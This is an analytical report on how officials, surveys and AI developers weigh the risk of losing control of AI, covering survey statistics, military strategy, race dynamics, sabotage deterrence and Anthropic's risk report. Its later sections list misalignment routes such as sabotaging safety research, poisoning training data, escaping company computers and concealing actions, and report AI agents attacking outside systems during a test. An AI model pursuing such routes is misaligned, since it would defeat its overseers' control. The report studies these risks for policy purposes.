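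In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the seven-category probability scale. The former analyst thinks seven categories are too many and proposes four.

### Who answered the survey

IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87% work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former National Security Council staff. Sixteen answered in an interview and the rest online. IST offered each person $150.

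Bridget Williams, a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, said at the launch event that her organization had found this group very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The survey is therefore unusual evidence of what people close to security decisions think, though it does not show the views of the whole profession.

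IST used a convenience sample, recruiting people through its professional networks and asking them to suggest others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably brought in too many people who already considered AI an important policy issue. More than half of the respondents listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and only 16% listed intelligence. In the foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that IST chose the sample size so that the group would not be "overly biased in either direction". However, a larger sample reduces random error without correcting bias in who was recruited.

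The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and was IST's partner in the project. It takes a position on AI risk, and in 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

The survey closed just before OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident in July 2026, so the answers do not reflect it.

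### The threats they ranked highest

When asked for their top three AI threats to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third at 39% each. Every respondent saw the list in the same order, which may have favored the options near the top.

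Twenty-five respondents answered optional questions on chemical and biological weapons, their own field. Of these, 33% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a bioweapon, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. But many pointed out that designing a pathogen is easier than growing, storing and spreading it. In a group this small, one person's answer can change a result by four percentage points.

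Among the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, 57% expected AI to favor attackers over defenders in the near term, although 81% also expected it to improve every kind of cyber defense listed. The nuclear section also had 42 respondents, who in their written answers feared an accident more than a deliberate attack. For example, an AI system might give a false warning in a crisis, and commanders with only minutes to decide might trust it.

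On military use in general, 62% put the speed of AI among their top three concerns, because it could push decisions to happen faster than human commanders can follow.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

IST asked about loss of control, mass death and extinction separately, and the answers were very different:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers between 15% and 75%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
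| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| Probability that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority of respondents said less than 1% |

The median estimate of the chance of loss of control was 33%, so at least half of the respondents put it at 33% or lower. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, wrongly reports that "33% expected that scenario to occur". Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which does not match the results either.

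Respondents also disagreed widely. Their answers clustered toward the two ends of the range, so few of them may hold the median view. In the intelligence agencies' terms, a quarter of respondents thought loss of control was "very unlikely" or less probable than that, and another quarter thought it was "likely" or more probable.

The gap between the first two rows of the table shows that respondents distinguished loss of control from catastrophe. A respondent who gave a 33% chance of losing control within ten years and a 3% chance of a catastrophe before 2050 would have to think that at most about one loss of control in eleven would lead to 10 million deaths by then.

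Respondents' written comments suggest some reasons. Several described loss of control as a slow erosion, in which people forget how much they have handed to AI and lose the skills to take it back. That could be very damaging without killing anyone. In *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), IST also expects loss of control to come gradually rather than overnight. Other respondents argued that people could still manage systems that have no will of their own. The comments were optional, so they do not show how many respondents held each view.

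Some respondents may also have expected operators to regain control. IST asked the cybersecurity group how confident they were that operators could do so if an AI system exceeded its intended scope. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The other 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built. For the main question, the press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the survey report says only "outside human control", which could include a temporary loss of control.

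Most respondents also expected very powerful AI soon. Their median best guess was 2032 for AGI and 2038 for the step from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is well above human level. Twenty people said the step to ASI would never happen. These forecasts deserve some caution because some experienced practitioners evidently found it hard to express their views as probabilities. IST asked respondents for the years by which they thought each event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and 17 people gave years in an impossible order, such as an earlier date for 90% than for 50%. IST kept those people's best guesses and discarded their other two figures.

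### The Compton constant

IST also wanted to know how much risk its respondents would accept. Shanahan and Reiner call this a "Compton constant" for AI, after the physicist Arthur Compton and the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

The novelist Pearl Buck published the best-known version of that story in 1959, after speaking to Compton. In her account, quoted in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020), Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly less, so the work continued.

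Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected this account, writing that there was never any such probability because ignition was "simply impossible". Three of the project's scientists explained in a 1946 report that burning air would always lose more energy through radiation than it gained from nuclear reactions. Bethe told Horgan, in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Compton had not seen the calculations and went on worrying.

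The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give 3 in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure.

Physicists could work out whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they understood the reactions involved, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how an advanced AI system will behave. A Compton constant for AI is therefore currently a matter of opinion.

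Unlike IST, Engels and colleagues define the term as the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control. They hope to estimate it from experiments more realistic than their games. They also point out that repeated risks add up. If developers relied on the same kind of oversight for one new system a year, and it had a 10% chance of failing permanently each time, the chance that humans were still in control would fall below 50% after about six and a half years.

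### Is the risk higher than they would accept?

IST asked respondents how much risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, put the limit below 1%. Another 26% would accept a risk of 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. The remaining responses included 24% who were too uncertain to name a limit.

IST then compared each person's limit with their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe before 2050. It found that 61% put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable, which is the survey's main headline. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put it in the same range and 39% put it in a lower one.

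The 61% is therefore about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. Shanahan and Reiner nevertheless write of "a majority of respondents" in the foreword. The title of one of the report's charts refers to "most experts" placing the risk above their threshold, though only 45% of the 56 did. Even if IST had picked the 56 at random, the margin of error on the 61% would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be just under half.

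The 16% who chose the same range for both questions are hard to classify. Someone who thinks the risk is 1.5% and would accept 4% would choose "one percent to under five percent" both times. IST counts that person as "at or above" the limit, although their estimate is less than half the risk they would accept.

The estimate covers every AI-caused catastrophe, no matter who is responsible, while the limit is the risk respondents consider worth taking for AI leadership. A respondent who mainly fears terrorists using a foreign model could therefore give an estimate above their limit and still want American companies to move faster.

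The comparison shows that at least 25 of the 56 people with security experience expect more risk than they think society should accept, but it does not establish that most of the profession does.

### Warning signs, AGI and the pace of development

Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical. Only 5% were very confident. The question was about the arrival of AGI, but Shanahan and Reiner treat the split as a disagreement about whether people would see a loss of control coming. Several respondents were more worried about what would happen after a warning. They wrote that no framework or threshold exists for making a decision in response to one.

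Some respondents rejected the idea of AGI. One did not consider AGI and ASI "useful constructs to inform policy". Others accused companies of defining the terms to attract investment, or argued that the military can improve its AI without deciding whether AGI is coming. For example, a procurement officer choosing software to sort satellite images doesn't need to know whether AGI will arrive by 2032. It is harder to plan for a loss of control without answering that question, because the danger depends on how capable AI becomes. Some respondents thought today's systems were overrated, while others thought AGI was inevitable and ASI would soon follow.

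Respondents were split on how to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, with 38% choosing a balance, 32% favoring safety and 29% favoring speed. Only 2% strongly prioritized speed. In written answers, some emphasized winning the competition with China, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if the United States ended up with less capable systems.

The practitioners agreed more on specific measures. Sixty-one percent supported arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons and 10% opposed them, although several supporters doubted that anyone could enforce them. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind that most resembles AGI.

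### Nuclear weapons and independent testing

Almost all respondents (96%) said humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not autonomously control the systems that commanders use to direct nuclear forces. Smaller majorities wanted to forbid AI from starting military action that could lead to war between states (70%), conducting autonomous cyber operations (67%) or using lethal force without human authorization (56%). A ban on using AI for mass surveillance had the least support, at 52%.

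A person can support the nuclear rule without estimating the risk of catastrophe or expecting AGI, which may be one reason for the agreement. Under the rule, a human could still make the final decision based on a false warning from an AI system, which is the accident the nuclear group feared most. Half of that group thought the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits, and 21% took a positive view.

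Many respondents complained that officials have to take AI companies' claims about their products "on faith" because the government cannot check them. They blamed a shortage of technical experts and years of low spending on testing. One respondent said that companies promise everything is possible but their models "fail drastically" in national-security settings. Others thought the government underestimates how fast AI is improving. An independent testing service would help with both problems by showing officials when a product is worse or more dangerous than its maker claims.

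Some respondents also feared that companies would use the government's dependence on them to shape policy for profit. Directive 203 requires intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including any motive or bias. A developer is often the best-informed source on its own model's abilities, but it also has a commercial interest in how they are described.

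## Governments weigh losing control against falling behind

A government that takes longer to test its AI systems is less likely to lose control of them but more likely to fall behind a rival. British and Chinese officials have publicly warned that AI could escape human control. The US military has decided that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

### The US military's case for speed

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wrote in a January 9, 2026, memorandum on the department's AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He did not estimate either risk or define alignment, so "imperfect alignment" could mean anything from a chatbot that misreads a request to a system that works against its operators.

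Hegseth ordered officials to:

- put the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release;
- set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute;
- write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, so that suppliers cannot add limits of their own.

He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use. The Pentagon's rule that people must exercise appropriate judgment over autonomous weapons is a department directive, not a statute, so the board might have power over it.

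The argument for speed is strongest in a war that has already begun. If an enemy's software finds targets in two minutes and an American unit needs twenty, the unit may be destroyed before its more careful methods do any good. Delay doesn't guarantee safety, since an older model may be less accurate and easier to hack than its replacement. Soldiers also find faults that laboratory testers miss, and Hegseth wants their feedback "within days not years".

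The armed forces have adopted AI quickly. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy's strategy repeats Hegseth's trade-off, and that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million, about half of the department's personnel, in June 2026.

### What the case for speed assumes

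Hegseth calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future", which assumes that rivals will keep developing it whatever the United States does. In the unclassified text, he does not name any rivals or estimate how close they are, but he says the United States is ahead. A country with a lead can use some of it for safety work. If the lead were nine months, for example, three months of extra testing would leave six. The argument for skipping those tests is much stronger if the lead is only a few weeks, or if rivals can steal each new model as soon as it is finished.

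The value of a lead also depends on how soon it helps and how long it lasts. Better software for sorting satellite images helps immediately, but the advantage disappears once the enemy has something similar. If that takes six months, the lead affects the outcome of a war only if it is fought in those months. A small lead could matter far more if AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, because the leading country might then pull further ahead every month. But developers would also have less time to find and correct a misaligned system before it built the next one.

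Hegseth's trade-off also assumes that an imperfect system still helps its owner. It often does, but that depends on how people use it. Suppose an AI system examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. It finds 9 of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles, or about 50. An analyst who checks the 59 flagged vehicles does not have to examine the other 941. If the system fires without a check, it destroys about 50 vehicles that were not launchers. The strategy includes a project for AI agents that would support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the same error rate could be tolerable in planning but disastrous in execution.

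This example treats errors as random, but a misaligned system might behave well in every exercise and fail when the stakes are highest. If the whole military used the same model, many units could fail together.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* contends that the department measures success by how quickly it adopts AI, not by reliability or performance. This criticism is partly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But the monthly measures he wanted for the leading projects are about speed, and he set no comparable measure for reliability. Few of the practitioners in the IST survey would favor speed as strongly as he does.

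### Why a race could leave both sides worse off

Critics of racing point out that a country could suffer from a loss of control no matter which country's AI caused it. In this invented example, two governments each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. Getting ahead is worth 10 points to the winner and costs the loser 10. Each government that goes fast creates a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost both sides 100 points, an expected loss of 5 points each. The table gives one government's expected result:

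| Its choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | −15 |
| Fast | 5 | −10 |

This government does better by going fast whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both go fast and lose 10 points, when they would have lost nothing if both had been careful. If each fast program carried a 15% chance of disaster instead, going fast would be the worse choice even if the rival did the same. Slowing down is in each government's own interest only when that chance is above 10%, so at lower risks they need an agreement to hold each other back.

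Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is one in a thousand would see little harm in racing, so much of the disagreement between Hegseth and his critics may come from different estimates of that chance. Each side also has to be able to check that the other is keeping to an agreement, because a government that slowed down while its rival secretly raced would get the worst result in the table.

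*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that racing would raise catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and leave safety researchers too little time. It also argues that the winner would be unlikely to dominate everyone else. For instance, China would still have nuclear weapons if an American company built AGI first. The paper concludes that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing at much less risk.

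### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

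A government that sees a rival close to superintelligence has reason to fear both that the rival will use the system to dominate everyone else and that it will lose control of the system. Either outcome could threaten the government's survival, so it has an incentive to stop the project. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then launch cyberattacks on the data center or its power supply, and bomb the data center as a last resort. If every major power knows that its rivals would do this, none has much to gain from a sudden bid for superintelligence.

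Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They want to make that situation stable. For example, governments could tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, and build large data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want controls on AI chips to keep dangerous systems from terrorists, and more chip manufacturing in the United States. Their strategy therefore allows much competition short of a race to superintelligence.

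*Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage risks military escalation and would probably slow AI development rather than stop it for good. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, missiles would be the only credible threat left, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence could still be useful, according to the paper, if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looked close, because mutual sabotage would slow both sides.

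It is also hard to know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a training run for a dangerous system may look from the outside much like one for an ordinary product. A government might act too late if it waited for certainty, or start the war it wanted to avoid if it acted on a false alarm. RAND researchers are less worried about war in general. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they described six ways AI could cause a major war and argued that it probably won't.

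### Could AI kill everyone?

The US government has paid for at least one much more alarming assessment. In 2022 the State Department commissioned a study from the small company Gladstone AI, which interviewed more than 200 people in government, AI companies and research. In its 2024 report, Gladstone warned of an "extinction-level threat to the human species" in the worst case and proposed making it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power. The State Department said the report did not represent the government's views, and Congress did not adopt the proposed limit.

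RAND took a narrower approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would prove it wrong. Vermeer explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

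The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. Fires in the most combustible areas would produce less ash than the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Extinction from engineered pathogens was plausible, but very hard for an AI to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. Several pathogens designed to work together might kill nearly everyone they infected, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

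**Geoengineering.** Ordinary climate change would probably leave some habitable places, such as land near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tons of them could make the whole planet too hot for people. The AI would have to organize their production without international monitors stopping it.

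The team found that AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the aim of doing so;
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail, according to Vermeer. He thinks someone could create a system with all four, even unintentionally, so the researchers could not rule out extinction.

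The study tested whether extinction was possible and did not try to measure its probability. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer considers extinction "highly unlikely", but that is a judgment about how hard it would be for AI to cause. It depends partly on the assumption that AI will still need people to run power stations and repair machines, a need that capable robots could remove. The study is also weak evidence about lesser disasters, because a nuclear war that left a million survivors would count as a failure for the AI, as would a permanent AI dictatorship over several billion people.

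Officials can use the four requirements even without a probability, because a government can watch for each one separately. For example, keeping AI out of nuclear launch systems removes one way it could gain control of the weapons, whether or not anyone ever builds an AI with the goal of causing extinction.

### British and Canadian preparations

In his annual speech on October 16, 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said the agency had to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, was mostly about terrorism and hostile states. The Independent reported that McCallum thought it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential for harm, though he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and that the intelligence agencies had begun work on it.

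McCallum called this a potential future risk and gave no date or probability. Researchers at the House of Lords Library, who brief members of Parliament's upper house, likewise wrote that the likelihood and severity of a loss of control were uncertain. The speech shows that the head of MI5 thinks the risk deserves some staff and attention now, which doesn't require expecting it to happen. MI5 can provide these without slowing British AI companies, so McCallum did not have to choose between safety and speed as Hegseth did.

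Canada held a scenarios workshop in March 2025. Scenarios let officials prepare for several possible futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is.

### China's warnings

The strongest official Chinese language on extinction appeared on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. The essay, Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter article on November 27.

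Jacques Thibodeau reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau cautions that readers could take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

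The survival warning is also a small part of the essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to deepfakes, AI-run attacks on water and power systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the failings of international institutions. The essay calls for safety red lines, early warning and emergency plans that keep AI under human control, but it also supports giving companies room to experiment and does not propose slowing AI development. It blames "unilateral export controls", an apparent reference to American limits on chip sales, for damaging the trust that countries need to assess AI risks together. It suggests that cooperation begin with easier subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

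China would gain if the United States slowed down or lifted its chip controls, so its government has a motive to stress the danger. An earlier commentary on the same website, Zhong Yan's *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), cited a July security incident at OpenAI as proof that America's market-led approach could send AI out of control. But *Qiushi* is written in Chinese mainly for Party officials, so it would be an odd place for a message meant only to influence Washington.

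In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that a new Chinese safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating" trend in AI, but that Beijing has also dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" intended to hold China back. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that worry researchers at the American AI company Anthropic.

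The U.S. and Chinese governments each tend to see the other as the obstacle to a safety agreement, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). As in the race example, both would gain from restraint, but neither trusts the other to keep to it.

### President Trump's change of position

On September 14, 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" as "a HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Several heads of AI companies had just called for more government oversight. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026).

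Ten days later, Trump received Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House. Before the meeting on September 24, Trump said of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi used the visit to call for safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments had meanwhile held their first AI dialogue, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On September 26, they agreed to formalize the talks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

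Trump's public position had softened by November 8, when CBS broadcast an interview in which he said, "I don't mind guardrails" (quoted in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). But he objected to any rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China, where he claimed companies face no such limits. In fact, China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, though they deal largely with content and data, not loss of control.

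The change was uneven. On November 19, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump warned against robust regulation that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi again called for human control. The next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to Thibodeau. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

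Trump had moved from denying the danger to saying that governments could manage it, but he never said how large he thought it was. A president can accept guardrails because he has come to believe the warnings, because voters want them, or because they might also bind China.

Trump's agreement with Xi was also vague. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers major military decisions more generally, but neither government has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An officer who approved 100 AI-selected targets in an hour would have 36 seconds for each, but could still count as a human involved in the decision.

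## AI developers who rate the danger high and keep building

Some developers of the most capable AI systems also give some of the highest estimates of the danger. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. Anthropic is still training more capable models, and it rates the catastrophic risk from its existing ones as low. Both judgments could be right, because Amodei's figure covers AI in general, including systems not yet built.

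### What leaders and staff have said

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the company's stock-market prospectus, reports Amodei's range but gives no date or time span for it. "Destroys humanity" could mean either extinction or a collapse that some people survive.

Several researchers were more specific in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at Anthropic, publicly resigned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon and two colleagues. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who wrote an influential paper with Amodei, added a warning.

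| Speaker | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI destroys humanity | Not given | 10% to 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Above 10% |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "The next few years" | No figure ("could happen") |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | No figure ("could") |
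| Paul Christiano, joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" | No figure ("meaningful risk") |

Only Hubinger gave an event, a period and a probability together, and that probability is a minimum. A 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year. If the yearly chance stayed the same, it would reach 23% over 25 years, near the top of Amodei's range. Amodei gave no period for his figure, so it is unclear whether the two disagree.

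Hubinger's estimate is about the future. He considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), but worries that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

These people chose to speak up, so their views may not be typical of the staff. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and Coxon wrote that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to encourage regulation that favors them over smaller competitors. Coxon does not fit that theory well because he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Colleagues who stayed do have a financial interest, but a warning of extinction could deter investors as easily as attract them.

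Leaders of other companies have endorsed warnings without giving numbers. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, as Fortune (2023) reported. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have signed it, since the expected harm would still be enormous. Signing also did not commit anyone to action. Altman had criticized an earlier open letter, which called for a six-month pause, for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

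More recent statements have been about the speed of AI development. In July 2026 Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing toward AI that builds its own successors was risky. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, welcomed Amodei's proposal to slow development, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Some months earlier, Musk had said that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

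### The case for building anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of AI ending in disaster depends on how people build and govern the technology, rather than being fixed. Developers decide how carefully to train a model, which safeguards to add and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

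Another part of the argument is that other companies and countries will build AI whatever Anthropic does, and that if careful developers left the field, authoritarian governments or less careful companies would build it first. Marks was blunter about why companies keep going, citing commercial pressure as well as the fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Amodei also expects a careful company to improve the others, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice and attracts employees or customers because of it, and its competitors then copy it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up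 the whole field.

Anthropic reduces the total risk only if the safeguards that others copy from it lower the risk more than the extra competition raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if the company did not exist. If the copied safeguards took off 8 percentage points and the competition added 5, the risk would fall to 17%, and Anthropic's staff could defend their work while calling the danger very high. If the competition added 12 points instead, the risk would rise to 24% with the same safeguards. Amodei's recruiting story is evidence that companies copy one another, but it does not show how much safer the copying makes them.

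Safety research also needs capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Pachocki thinks researchers will need still more powerful AI to make later systems safe. But needing capable models does not mean companies must build the next ones quickly, and Amodei now says they should take more time.

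The last argument for continuing to build is AI's potential benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he thinks delaying AI would mean more people die.

Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that companies should slow down. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave a timeframe and a scale of damage for this scenario, which his 10% to 25% estimate lacks, but did not say how likely it was.

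Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, but he still considers a full stop to model training "both infeasible and undesirable".

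### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

Developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, tie test results to required safeguards, so developers can decide whether to release a model without estimating the probability of extinction.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model passes the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that its model had passed CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

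Anthropic then released the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while only approved people and organizations have direct access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Some of the safeguards are classifiers, programs that screen exchanges and block dangerous ones. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. It kept this arrangement for *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November.

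The safeguards an AI developer has in use can be weaker than its written safety framework. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not covered some of its traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap involved 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

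### One risk report from threat model to conclusion

Anthropic made that disclosure in its second company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document on the models the company had on July 15, 2026, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The report covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

The misalignment section is about an AI that does catastrophic harm on purpose, so careless code and honest mistakes don't count. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists the eight routes to disaster that Anthropic considered:

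- doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways;
- undermining particular safety projects;
- hiding weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use;
- poisoning the training data of future models;
- escaping from the company's computers and operating independently;
- running inside the company for a long time without permission;
- undermining research at other AI developers;
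- undermining the decisions of major governments.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment that is already known, unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in circumstances testers may have missed. For each kind, the company considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do and what share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. The product of these three factors is the expected harm, and the sum across the three kinds is the total risk.

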